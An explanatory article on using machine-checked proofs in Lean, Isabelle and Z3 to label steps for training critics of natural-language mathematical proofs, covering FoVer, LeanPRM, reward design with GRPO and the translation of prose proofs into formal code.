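# Machine-Checked Proofs as Ground Truth for Training Natural-Language Critics

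## What are proof assistants and critics, and why is ground truth for critics scarce?

A proof assistant is software in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a machine can check every inference. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are well-known examples. A critic is a language model that reads an argument in ordinary prose and judges whether it holds and, if not, where and why it fails. Researchers have recently used proof assistants' results as ground truth, meaning the labels that training treats as correct, to train critics that read only prose.

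Such critics are needed because AI could write proofs faster than people can check them. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them flawless. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. Long arguments are even harder to get right. A reasoner that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes 1,000 steps without an error about 0.004% of the time. Kontorovich proposes asking for a formal proof with every paper. But in September 2025 he could not yet even state most of the theorems that interested him in a formal language, and mathematicians still write proofs in prose, which a person or a machine has to check.

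AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Using a critic is one candidate method, since a person who would never find the flaw in a fifty-page proof may still be able to judge a specific objection to one of its steps.

### A proof in prose and in Lean

One theorem that needs no background is that the sum of two even natural numbers is even. Here is a proof in prose. Let a and b be even. Then there are natural numbers w₁ and w₂ with a = 2w₁ and b = 2w₂. So a + b = 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 2(w₁ + w₂), which is twice a natural number and therefore even.

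Lean's own tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, uses the same theorem as an example. A version close to the tutorial's shorter one is:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even {a b : Nat} (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨w1, hw1⟩, ⟨w2, hw2⟩ => ⟨w1 + w2, by rw [hw1, hw2, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines `IsEven n` to mean that there exists a k with n = 2 * k. The next line names the theorem and states that, for any natural numbers a and b, a proof ha that a is even and a proof hb that b is even yield a proof that a + b is even. The proof itself comes after the `:=`. The `match` unpacks each hypothesis into a number and a fact about that number, so w1 comes with hw1, the fact that a = 2 * w1, and w2 comes with the corresponding fact about b. The last pair of angle brackets likewise pairs the number w1 + w2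 with a proof that a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2).

The word `by` introduces a tactic, a command that constructs a piece of proof so the user doesn't have to write it out. Here the tactic `rw` (for "rewrite") replaces a and b with 2 * w1 and 2 * w2, then multiplies out the bracket using `Nat.mul_add`, a fact in Lean's library. Both sides of the equation are then identical.

Trust in the result depends on the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that checks every inference. In Lean, a statement is a type in the programming sense, and a proof is an expression of that type (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*). Checking a proof is therefore type checking. The kernel works out the type of the expression after `:=` and tests whether it matches the statement the user wrote. For `sum_even`, it has confirmed that, for any natural numbers a and b and any proofs that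 they are even, the expression produces a number and a proof that twice this number is a + b.

A proof that uses `rw` can be trusted without trusting `rw` itself. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, explains that tactics are untrusted code. They must produce a proof in the kernel's minimal language, and the kernel checks that proof. A bug in a tactic can make a good proof fail, but it cannot get a bad one past the kernel. Rocq's manual describes the same division between tactics and kernel. Users still have to trust the logic, the kernel and the computer that runs it, but the kernel can be cross-checked because it is small enough for outsiders to write their own versions.

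The kernel has not checked that `IsEven` means what a reader means by "even". If the 2 in the definition is changed to a 3, the kernel accepts the same proof under the same name, although the theorem is now about multiples of three. Lean's reference manual states that the software can establish that a statement has a proof but cannot tell whether the statement is the one its author intended.

In practice, most people import the definition of evenness from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, instead of writing their own. Mathlib's definition differs slightly. According to its documentation, a is even if a = r + r for some r, while an older version used a = 2 * c. Mathlib makes formal proof practical beyond toy examples because a proof can cite anything already in the library. At the end of 2024, Yang and colleagues counted about 161,000 theorems and 83,000 definitions there. Rothgang's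 *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026) reports 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions by August 2026, many of them generated automatically, from 770 contributors. The fastest of the rival checkers run in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* checks the complete library, 112 million lines of exported proof, in about a minute.

### What a critic does

Now suppose a student, or a language model, hands in this proof of the same theorem:

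1. Let a and b be even numbers.
2. By the definition of even, there is a number k with a = 2k and b = 2k.
3. Therefore a + b = 2k + 2k = 2(2k).
4. Since 2k is a whole number, a + b is even.

The theorem is true and the last line states it correctly, but the proof is wrong. Step 2 uses the same k for both numbers, which assumes that a and b are equal. This is a common mistake, and the annotated classroom proof in *sum of two evens is even* includes a warning that the definition requires two different variable names.

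A critic's verdict on such a proof can take several forms. It can be a set of step labels, which mark each step correct or incorrect. Here step 1 is correct and step 2 is incorrect. It can also identify the first error, the earliest step at which the proof stops being sound, which here is step 2. Or it can be a written criticism, such as: "Step 2 takes the same k for a and b, so the argument covers only the case a = b. For a = 2 and b = 4 there is no such k. Write b = 2m instead, and the sum is 2(k + m)." A written criticism is the most useful form to a person, who can test it against the example without redoing the proof.

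Step 3 follows from step 2, but datasets have different conventions for labelling steps 3 and 4. Some mark only the steps that are themselves mistaken, and some stop labelling at the first error. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) marks the first error and everything after it as incorrect. Two critics can therefore agree about the mathematics and still receive different scores, so reported accuracy on step labels depends partly on the labelling convention.

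A critic that scores every step is called a process reward model, or PRM. To rank whole solutions, researchers combine the step scores, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest. They then use the ranking for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the critic picks one, or as a reward in further training. An outcome reward model instead gives the whole solution a single score and learns only from whether the final answer was right.

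The standard evidence that step labels are useful comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The team trained a process model and an outcome model from GPT-4 and used each to choose among sampled solutions. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process model chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. The two training sets were not comparable, so the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and the process model again did better. Their explanation is that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking a long solution wrong adds little information, whereas a step label shows where the error is.

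### Where the labels would come from

Training a critic on proofs therefore requires many proofs with reliable labels on their steps. For exercises with a numerical answer, checking that answer against a key is an easy substitute for such labels, but proofs have no such answer to check. Yang and colleagues point out that nearly every problem in the AIME, an American school competition, has a numerical solution, while none of the Millennium Prize Problems does. A proof problem states the conclusion in the question, so any attempt can end with the right sentence, even a flawed one like the proof above.

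Even when a problem has a known answer, a solution that reaches it may contain faulty reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set for finding mistakes in worked solutions, 32.2% of the correct-answer solutions to OlympiadBench problems contained a wrong step, as did 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. Those solutions came from 2024 models, and results for today's models will differ, but they show that checking only the final answer can miss many flawed solutions to harder problems.

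The obvious remedy is to pay people to read the steps. Lightman and colleagues did this to build PRM800K, which is still the reference point for scale. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or ambiguous. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and the team removed people whose quality later slipped. The team still discarded more than 250,000 labels, which came from quality-control items and from tasks that labellers could not complete. Human labels were too expensive for the controlled comparisons, so the researchers used their largest process model as the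 labeller instead.

This effort relied heavily on answer keys. The labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings. Most of the solutions they read had scored well with the current critic but reached a wrong answer, so each of these was known to contain at least one mistake. Neither aid exists for proofs. Labellers also become scarcer as the mathematics gets harder, because a step in a research paper may need a specialist to check it. Specialists can also take a long time to agree, and Yang and colleagues cite the long controversy over the claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers mathematical problems with images, describes human annotation as high in quality but slow, costly and hard to scale.

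The other established method of labeling steps needs no human annotators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one that can still lead to the right answer. They cut a solution off after a given step and have a model complete it several times (eight in their experiments), with each completion called a rollout. Under the "hard" rule, the step gets a 1 if any rollout ends in the known answer and a 0 otherwise. Under the "soft" rule, it gets the fraction that do, so three successes in eight give 0.375. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation by testing the halfway point of a solution first. If any rollout from there succeeds, the error must be in the second half, and if none does, it is very likely in the first.

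Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rollout labels are noisy, because a strong model may reach the right answer even after a wrong step, and a weak one may miss it even after a right step. The labels are still useful. When Wang and colleagues used the resulting critic as a reward, the accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

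The method works only if the continuations have an answer to reach. If the flawed proof about even numbers is cut off after the bad step 2, practically every continuation will arrive at "a + b is even", so step 2 will get full marks. To tell good continuations from bad ones, somebody would have to judge whether each finished proof was valid, which is what the critic was meant to learn.

### Labels from formal code

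A proof assistant checks each inference, so it doesn't need a known final answer to compare against. Suppose someone writes the flawed proof in Lean, with one line of code for each sentence. The two hypotheses supply two separate numbers, w1 and w2. The line for step 2 would have to establish that b = 2 * w1, but nothing in the context provides this, so Lean reports an error on that line. Mapping the error back to the matching sentence gives step 2 its label without a human reader.

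The method uses a proof checker to collect such labels in bulk from formal code, then uses the labels to help train a critic that takes only prose as input. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues build their training set this way with Lean. An earlier system, FoVer by Kamoi and colleagues, belongs to what *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes as a recent line of step-level verifiers that learn from formal tools instead of human annotation.

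A reliable kernel does not guarantee a correct label, for three reasons. First, the person or model that translates the prose into formal code (called autoformalization when a model does it) may make a mistake, so that the kernel accepts an argument that differs from the one in the prose. Second, Lean can reject a line of code for reasons unrelated to the mathematics, so a rejection may be misleading. Third, a good criticism may have no formal version, so no checker can confirm it.

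## How can a proof assistant's verdict become a label on a sentence of prose?

FoVer and LeanPRM avoid the risk of mistranslating existing prose by having a model write new proofs. In FoVer, the model writes only formal steps, and the critic trains on those and is applied to prose only after training. In LeanPRM, the model writes each sentence together with the Lean code that carries it out, and the critic trains on the sentences.

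### FoVer: training on formal steps

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, build their training data in two stages. First, a language model receives a problem in formal notation, with a few examples of the expected format, and writes a step-by-step solution in the same notation. The solution may contain bad reasoning, but a checking tool must be able to read it, so the team samples again until the tool can. Second, the tool labels each step. For logic problems the tool is Z3, which checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For arithmetic it is Isabelle.

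Their own example has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A. The problem is whether C follows. To check the answer "yes" as a whole, Z3 takes the premises, adds the negation of C, and looks for a way to make everything true together:

(¬A ∨ B) ∧ (¬B ∨ C) ∧ A ∧ ¬C

There is none. A is true, so B must be true, so C must be true, which contradicts ¬C. The conclusion therefore follows.

Now suppose the model's solution has two steps. Step 1 infers B from A and "A implies B". Step 2 infers C from B and "A implies B". Kamoi and colleagues apply the same test to each step separately, using only the premises that the step cites. For step 1 the formula is (¬A ∨ B) ∧ A ∧ ¬B, which no assignment of truth values satisfies, so the step is correct. For step 2 the formula is B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C, which is true when A and B are true and C is false, so the step is incorrect.

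C does follow from the full set of premises, but step 2 cited "A implies B" when it needed "B implies C". The label applies to the inference as written, whether or not its conclusion is true. Rollout labeling would probably have marked this step correct, because the solution ends in the right answer.

The same mistake appears in the real training data. In one item, the model has to prove or disprove ¬B from a long list of facts, and it derives ¬B from fact 6, which is ¬BA. BA is a separate predicate in this notation, so fact 6 has no bearing on B, and Z3 rejects the step. The model could have derived ¬B directly from fact 14, which is ¬A ∧ ¬B.

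By default, Isabelle halts at the first error. The team works around this with the keyword `sorry`, a placeholder that Isabelle accepts in place of a proof. They first put `sorry` in every step. If Isabelle still reports an error, the fault is in the syntax (one model wrote × where Isabelle requires *), and they throw the solution out. Otherwise, they check each step by putting `sorry` in all the others and running Isabelle again, which takes about three seconds per step.

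Both tools therefore check a step as if the earlier steps were right. Under this rule, step 3 of the flawed proof about even numbers would count as correct.

Judging steps in isolation can also miss circular reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a solution that should prove A from B, "B implies C" and "C implies A". It derives C, but instead of applying the last premise, it assumes A and then concludes A. Each step passes when checked by itself. To keep the pipeline simple, the team left out logic problems that involve assumptions, including all proofs by contradiction. They suggest that adding a check on the whole solution would make it possible to include such problems.

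The resulting dataset, FoVer-40K, has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them errors. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, each wrote 10,000 steps on logic problems from the FLDx2 collection, and Z3 labelled them. Qwen wrote the other 20,000 as Isabelle proofs about grade-school word problems.

Qwen also turned those word problems into Isabelle theorems, sometimes badly. One theorem assumes that Simon's age in 2010 equals his current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005), which makes no sense in any question about ages. The final step of the attempted proof replaces the expression in parentheses with 83, and Isabelle correctly rejects it. The label is still correct despite the garbled theorem, because the critic reads the same theorem that Isabelle checked.

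The team trains the critic by ordinary supervised learning. It reads the problem and then the steps one at a time, and after each step it outputs the word "correct" or "incorrect". Its score r for a step is the probability it puts on "correct" when those two words are the only options. If y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss over a solution's steps is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ [ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

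The paper omits the minus sign needed to make the sum a loss that training can minimize. A critic that gives 0.9 to a correct step incurs a loss of about 0.11. If the step is in fact wrong, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized most. In practice the team computes the loss only on the last step of each training item, because those steps are evenly split between correct and incorrect.

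The critic scores prose using the same template, filled in with an English problem and English steps. Given a puzzle about the ages of Alice, Beth and Erica, it scores "Beth is 30 + 5 = 35 years old" exactly as it scored a line of Isabelle. The score for a whole solution is its lowest step score.

Kamoi and colleagues point out that earlier researchers trained models to write symbolic proofs and saw little benefit in ordinary language, so it isn't obvious that training a critic on formal proofs should help it judge prose. They suggest that this training disturbs the model less because a critic answers with the same two words whether it reads formal or ordinary language, but they did not test this explanation separately. The critic may also pick up some of the formal tools' strictness. On one solution, it marked down a step for rounding 5.444… to 5.44, although the rounding was harmless there.

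A similar recipe can be used outside logic and arithmetic. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) applies one to planning problems in a formal planning language and obtains about a million steps.

### LeanPRM: a sentence and its Lean step

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published LeanPRM in October 2026. They start from about 17,800 theorem statements that other projects had already put into Lean, so nobody has to formalize the question. In a single call, a model writes a numbered proof that pairs each sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean step that carries it out. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier portion. The instructions require the sentences to form a complete proof that a reader could follow without the code. They also forbid the model from using one of Lean's automatic tactics for the main argument, because a single line of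 code would then correspond to several claims in the prose.

The model never sees Lean's verdict on its code. If it did, it would fix its mistakes or give up, and the team would lose the errors they want to label. The model is never asked to make mistakes. It always tries to prove the theorem, and many of the theorems are hard enough that it fails.

Lean then compiles the finished proof. A tactic works on a list of open goals. According to Lean's reference manual, it either succeeds, possibly leaving new goals, or fails because it can make no progress. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use these outcomes to reward models that write formal proofs. They treat a tactic that is absent from Lean's error log as locally sound, even if the proof as a whole fails, and they sort the tactics by position to find the earliest one with an error.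 In LeanPRM, each Lean step belongs to one sentence, so the position of the error identifies the corresponding sentence.

In one example from the corpus, the theorem states that for every exponent k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. The model tried n = 1, which is not greater than N when N ≥ 1.

| Step | Content of the sentence | Lean step | Label |
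|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix a bound N. | `intro N` | correct |
| 2 | Try n = 1. | `use 1` | correct |
| 3 | Two things remain: 1 > N, and the divisibility. | `constructor` | correct |
| 4 | Check that 1 > N. | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | incorrect |
| 5 | The only divisor of 1 is 1, so the sum is 1, which 1 divides. | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | incorrect |

The proof cannot succeed after step 2 chooses 1, because 1 cannot exceed every bound. But `use 1` succeeds, since it only proposes a candidate and leaves Lean with new goals to prove. The proof fails at step 4, where it has to show that 1 > N. The label is defensible because proposing a candidate asserts nothing false. Still, a person marking this proof might well object at step 2, and the first failing step can come some way after the choice that caused the failure.

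The full sentence for step 4 also includes an admission that the inequality need not hold and is the weak point of the construction. A critic trained on such admissions could learn to spot them instead of errors. The team therefore removes an incorrect proof if its first failing step contains a phrase such as "unjustified" or "does not follow". This filter removed 55.2% of the incorrect proofs from an earlier version of the pipeline and only 2.3% of those from the version without feedback. The comparison was not controlled, but it gives some support to the decision to keep the compiler's output from the model. The n = 1 proof contains none of the listed phrases, so the filter kept it.

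### The second model call

After Lean has run, the pipeline makes a second model call, giving the model the statement, the steps and the compiler's output. If the proof compiled, the model checks whether the prose describes the same argument as the code. If it does, every step counts as correct. If compilation failed because the mathematics is false, unjustified or incomplete, the model names the first failing step and classifies the mistake. If the failure is mechanical, such as a missing parenthesis or an outdated lemma name, the model gets one chance to patch the code, and the pipeline keeps the proof only if the patched version compiles. The pipeline also discards ill-posed statements, malformed output, and proofs whose prose and code describe different mathematics.

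When patching, the model may not change the prose, the theorem or any claim, and it may not add a hint or swap one tactic for another. Under looser rules, the label could describe a better proof than the one the critic reads.

When a proof stops before reaching its conclusion, the last step gets the incorrect label. In one nineteen-step proof, the author model was supposed to find two distinct real numbers at which a sum of quadratics vanishes. It established an inequality, defined S as a certain sum, and stopped. The sentence defining S gets the incorrect label because the proof is unfinished, even though the sentence itself contains no error.

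Lean alone doesn't determine a LeanPRM label. A model also has to judge whether the sentences match the code when a proof compiles, and whether the mathematics is at fault when it fails. FoVer used Isabelle's `sorry` deliberately, but in LeanPRM, Lean's `sorry` is a loophole because it lets a proof compile with steps left unproved. The instructions forbid it, but a text search of the training set found one proof that contains `sorry` and is still labeled correct.

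LeanPRM marks every step after the first error incorrect, even steps that are true in themselves, such as step 5 in the table. It does this because a later step starts from a point the argument never validly reached. Kim and Yun follow the same rule. When they dropped it, their prover's solve rate fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points on two benchmarks. Some of these drops are no larger than the reported spread in the scores, and the experiment tested models that write Lean, so it only weakly supports using the rule for a critic of prose.

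The rule also allows only fifteen sets of labels for a fourteen-step proof (about the average length in the corpus), one for each step where the first error could occur and one for no error. Labelling every step is therefore the same task as finding the first error.

### The corpus

The pipeline produced a labelled proof for 13,940 of the 17,800 statements. After the team removed duplicates, empty proofs and proofs whose wording revealed the error, 13,007 remained. They then dropped the attempts that first failed in the formal code rather than in the mathematics, because an audit found that most of those steps were sound. That left 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 steps, all labelled without human annotators. Given the rule for later steps, these labels amount to 10,634 judgements of where, if anywhere, a proof first fails.

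Nearly all of the proofs come from two collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. The team chose problems from NuminaMath-LEAN that a model had rated hard, and three-quarters of the 5,312 resulting proofs are incorrect. They did not select for difficulty in Lean-Workbook, and 94% of its 5,071 proofs are correct. A critic could therefore get about 84% of these verdicts right just by learning to tell the collections apart. To remove this shortcut, the team repeats examples of the rarer verdict within each collection until the two verdicts balance. Lean-Workbook supplied fewer than 300 incorrect proofs, so each appears about seventeen times in a full pass over the balanced set, and the critic sees few distinct mistakes on that kind of problem.

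### The reward

LeanPRM's critic reads the theorem and the numbered sentences, writes out its reasoning, and then labels every step and gives the proof an overall verdict. Its reward depends on the labels and the verdict:

```
reward = 0.7 × S + 0.3 × V
```

V is 1 if the critic's overall verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. S is the score for the steps. On a flawed proof, S is the product of two recalls, Rc and Ri. Rc is the share of correct steps that the critic marks correct, and Ri is the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect. On a sound proof, S is 1 if the critic marks every step correct and 0 otherwise. The reward is zero if the output is malformed, lacks a reasoning section, or has a verdict that contradicts its own step labels.

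The paper works through a six-step proof in which steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A critic that flags only step 6 has marked all four correct steps correctly, so Rc = 1. It has caught one of the two incorrect steps, so Ri = 1/2 and S = 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. Having flagged a step, it must also call the proof incorrect, so V = 1. The reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. The same formula gives the rewards for other responses to this proof:

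| Steps the critic flags | Rc | Ri | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.65 |
| all six | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The last two rows show why the team multiplies the recalls. A critic could give every step the same label without reading the proof. If the reward were the share of steps labelled correctly, a critic that flagged nothing would score 4/6 on this proof. If it were the average of the two recalls, either constant answer would score 1/2. With the product, either constant answer gets a step score of zero, because one of the recalls is zero.

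This protection applies only to proofs that contain both correct and incorrect steps. If the first step is wrong, every step is incorrect by convention. Rc then has no steps to count, so the formula sets it to 1, and a critic that flags everything gets the full score. A critic that never flags anything is right on every sound proof, so it would average 0.5 on the balanced training set, where half of the proofs are sound.

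The formula also penalizes near misses unevenly. In the example, flagging one step too early brings a smaller penalty than flagging one step too late, because it mislabels one of four correct steps rather than one of two incorrect ones. The reverse holds when the first error comes near the beginning of a long proof.

### Group relative policy optimization

FoVer's loss requires the correct output at each position, which is easy to supply when the output is one word. LeanPRM's critic writes a page of reasoning before its labels, and there is no reference answer for that reasoning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the critic generates various responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

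A reward of 0.65 may be good on a hard proof but poor on an easy one, so training needs a standard to compare it with. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict the reward that the first can expect. This second model is often about as large as the first, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. (Reinforcement learning researchers also call it a "critic", but it is unrelated to critics of proofs.) *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which doesn't need the second model. The model being trained answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward becomes the standard. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of every word in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for an answer with a negative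 one.

Suppose the critic responds eight times to the six-step proof. Two responses find the error exactly and earn 1, four flag only step 6 and earn 0.65, and two accept the whole proof and earn 0. The average is 0.575 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. The exact responses get an advantage of about +1.18, the late ones +0.21, and the accepting ones −1.59. Being one step late is slightly better than average, so training encourages it a little. As the critic improves, the average rises without anyone adjusting it. If six of the eight responses are later exact and two are late, the average is 0.91 and the late responses get −1.73.

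A group in which every answer earns the same reward provides no such comparison. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all samples succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model. LeanPRM's critic therefore learns nothing from a flawed proof if all eight responses accept it. If even one response finds a fault, the accepting responses fall below average and training makes them less likely. This discourages the critic from accepting every proof, but only if it sometimes flags a fault.

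LeanPRM uses modest settings, with 64 proofs per update and eight responses per proof. The main critics train for 500 updates, or 256,000 graded responses in total. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, so its group averages were less subject to chance. To keep the critic from changing too fast, LeanPRM limits the credit for making a word much more or less likely than it was before the update, and adds a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The team trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters this way.

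### What the two critics learn from

| | FoVer | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Text the critic reads in training | Logical formulas and Isabelle steps | English sentences |
| Models whose errors it sees | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Subjects | Logical deduction, grade-school word problems | Mostly algebra, inequalities and number theory |
| Label for a valid step after an error | Correct | Incorrect |
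| Source of the label | Z3 or Isabelle | Lean and a second model call |

FoVer's labels are more trustworthy than LeanPRM's. Z3 or Isabelle checks the same text that the critic reads, so a label can be wrong only if there is a fault in the tool or in the code that runs it one step at a time. It is less certain that a critic trained on formulas can judge English. LeanPRM's critic is trained on the kind of text it will judge in use, but its labels come from checking lines of Lean, and they hold for the sentences only if the model that wrote both the Lean and the sentences made them match.

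LeanPRM's English is peculiar because each sentence has to correspond to a piece of code. One proof in the corpus opens with a statement that the reasoning is classical and so may use the decidability of equality. Few mathematicians would write that, but the sentence is there because the Lean proof begins with the tactic `classical`. By contrast, a later step of the same proof puts a complete argument by strong induction into a single sentence. Lean's error marks that step as wrong without showing where in the induction the gap is.

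FoVer's errors come from the same two models that are then trained as critics, so each critic is trained on the kind of mistake it would make itself. These are small models from 2024 working on simple problems, and many of their mistakes are elementary, such as the 83 in the example about Simon's age. LeanPRM's errors come from much stronger models attempting harder theorems. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's mistakes may be less varied than those a proof critic should detect. Neither dataset includes mistakes by human authors.

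LeanPRM covers a wider range of subjects than FoVer, but it is limited to theorems that other people have already stated in Lean. These include some calculus and combinatorics besides the main subjects. Only six of its proofs come from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, and all six are correct, so the critic never sees a faulty proof from that source. FoVer uses simple tasks to keep its first pipeline manageable; according to the paper, harder tasks should become practical as models get better at writing valid formal solutions. Neither method can label an existing prose proof, because it has no formal steps to check.

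## Can proofs already written in prose be translated and checked?

Checking an existing prose proof starts with writing formal code for it. A model can translate the theorem's statement into Lean, search for any formal proof of that statement, or translate the given proof step by step. These tasks get harder in that order, and only the last can produce step labels.

The theorem in the flawed proof about even numbers, for example, is true, so a prover would quickly find a correct argument and Lean would accept it. But nothing in that argument corresponds to the student's step 2, so Lean's acceptance is no evidence about what the student wrote.

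### Translating the statement

If the theorem's statement is translated incorrectly, any proof that follows is a proof of the wrong statement, and the code can still compile. *PROOFBRIDGE* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to test for such mistakes. It starts with a trusted Lean version of the theorem, usually written by an expert. A model then tries to prove in Lean that the trusted version and the newly generated one imply each other.

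Without restrictions, any two true theorems would pass this test. Each implies the other, since one can prove either while ignoring the other. The team therefore allows only simple tactics such as `rfl`, `simp` and `ring`, which tend to succeed when the two statements are close rewordings.

ProofBridge had 32 attempts at each of 244 problems, mostly from school competitions. It produced a theorem and proof that compiled for 95.49% of the problems, but a theorem that passed the equivalence test for only 62.70%. Adding randomly chosen examples to a smaller prover's prompt raised its compilation rate from 75.00% to 93.85% but lowered its equivalence rate from 40.16% to 31.56%. The equivalence test checks only the theorem's statement, not its proof, and it needs a trusted formal version to compare against, which a new theorem in prose doesn't have.

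In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge the match without a trusted version to compare against. The model reads a problem in prose and a Lean statement and decides whether they mean the same thing. It does not judge proofs. One problem in the team's benchmark asks for a proof that 572 is not a juggling sequence, a notion from combinatorics. The Lean version compiles, but it defines an unrelated function based on whether numbers are odd or even, names it `juggling_sequence`, and states that the function takes the value 572 for some input.

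The benchmark has 500 such pairs, half of them faithful. The team trained the critic with group relative policy optimization on 4,000 examples with expert labels. The critic received a reward of 1 for the right verdict in the right format and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Faithful translations accepted | Unfaithful translations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 85.6% | 96.0% | 75.2% |
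| Qwen3-32B after training | 87.0% | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2% | 95.6% | 82.8% |

Training added only 1.4 points of overall accuracy, but it made the model much stricter. Strictness suits a filter because the translator can replace a good statement that the filter rejects, whereas a bad statement that gets through ends up in the data.

Peng and colleagues then used the critic as such a filter on 300 competition problems. The translator's accuracy was 42.7% on its first attempt, 59.0% when it retried until its code compiled, and 86.0% when it also had to satisfy the critic. But in a separate run on 500 problems, the translator produced an acceptable statement for only 52.8% within 200 attempts. The team used the pipeline to build a collection of 509,358 statements, and human checks found 69% to 100% of the translations correct, depending on the source. These were 2025 models,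 and newer ones should do better.

### One lemma for each step

A step-by-step translation of a proof must include its mistakes. LeanTutor and LeanSide, two Berkeley systems that check students' proofs, have to translate mistakes all the time.

*LeanTutor*, by Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, works with 371 proofs about basic natural-number arithmetic. The system translates each proof one sentence at a time into a Lean tactic and compiles after each. If Lean reports only that goals remain, the system counts the step as correct. It treats any other error as the student's mistake, although Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the translator may be at fault. The translator was often at fault in their experiments. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, the system translated 32.9% of the steps correctly, or 56.8% when it could consult a model solution from the course staff.

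In *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), one module writes each step of a proof as a Lean lemma with `sorry` in place of the proof, and another tries to fill in the proof without changing the claim. The system was tried in an undergraduate linear algebra course, and experts reviewed 137 proofs from 23 study sessions. It changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). A common cause was the loop that rewrites a statement until it compiles. If a student leaves out a transpose, the matrices may no longer have compatible dimensions, so Lean rejects the statement and the model puts the transpose back.

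To expose such changes, LeanSide translates every lemma back into English with a model that sees the Lean code but not the student's proof. The student then checks whether the translation says what they meant. Students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps. This check requires the proof's author to be available.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the one-lemma-per-step idea to solutions written by language models. In one example, n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the solution replaces (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) with 4 × 6 × 1. GPT-4o writes the Lean claim that the two products leave the same remainder, and a prover tries up to 16 times to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proof found, or proof not found.

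"Proof not found" is hard to interpret because the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may be too weak. Safe does not attempt to prove that a step is false, so none of its states is evidence of an error.

### FaithSieve: local steps and typed obligations

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to supply that evidence. Their system takes a numbered prose proof and returns either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step. It uses Lean to check selected inferences, but only after a model has judged their Lean translations faithful.

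The selection matters because of what the team calls the locality problem. Suppose a proof derives b from a, and then c from b. A prover that shows that a implies c has checked neither step. In the flawed proof about even numbers, a is the assumption that both numbers are even, b is the claim that one k serves for both, and c is the conclusion that the sum is even. Here a implies c and b implies c, but a does not imply b. A strong prover could prove c from a without using the false step.

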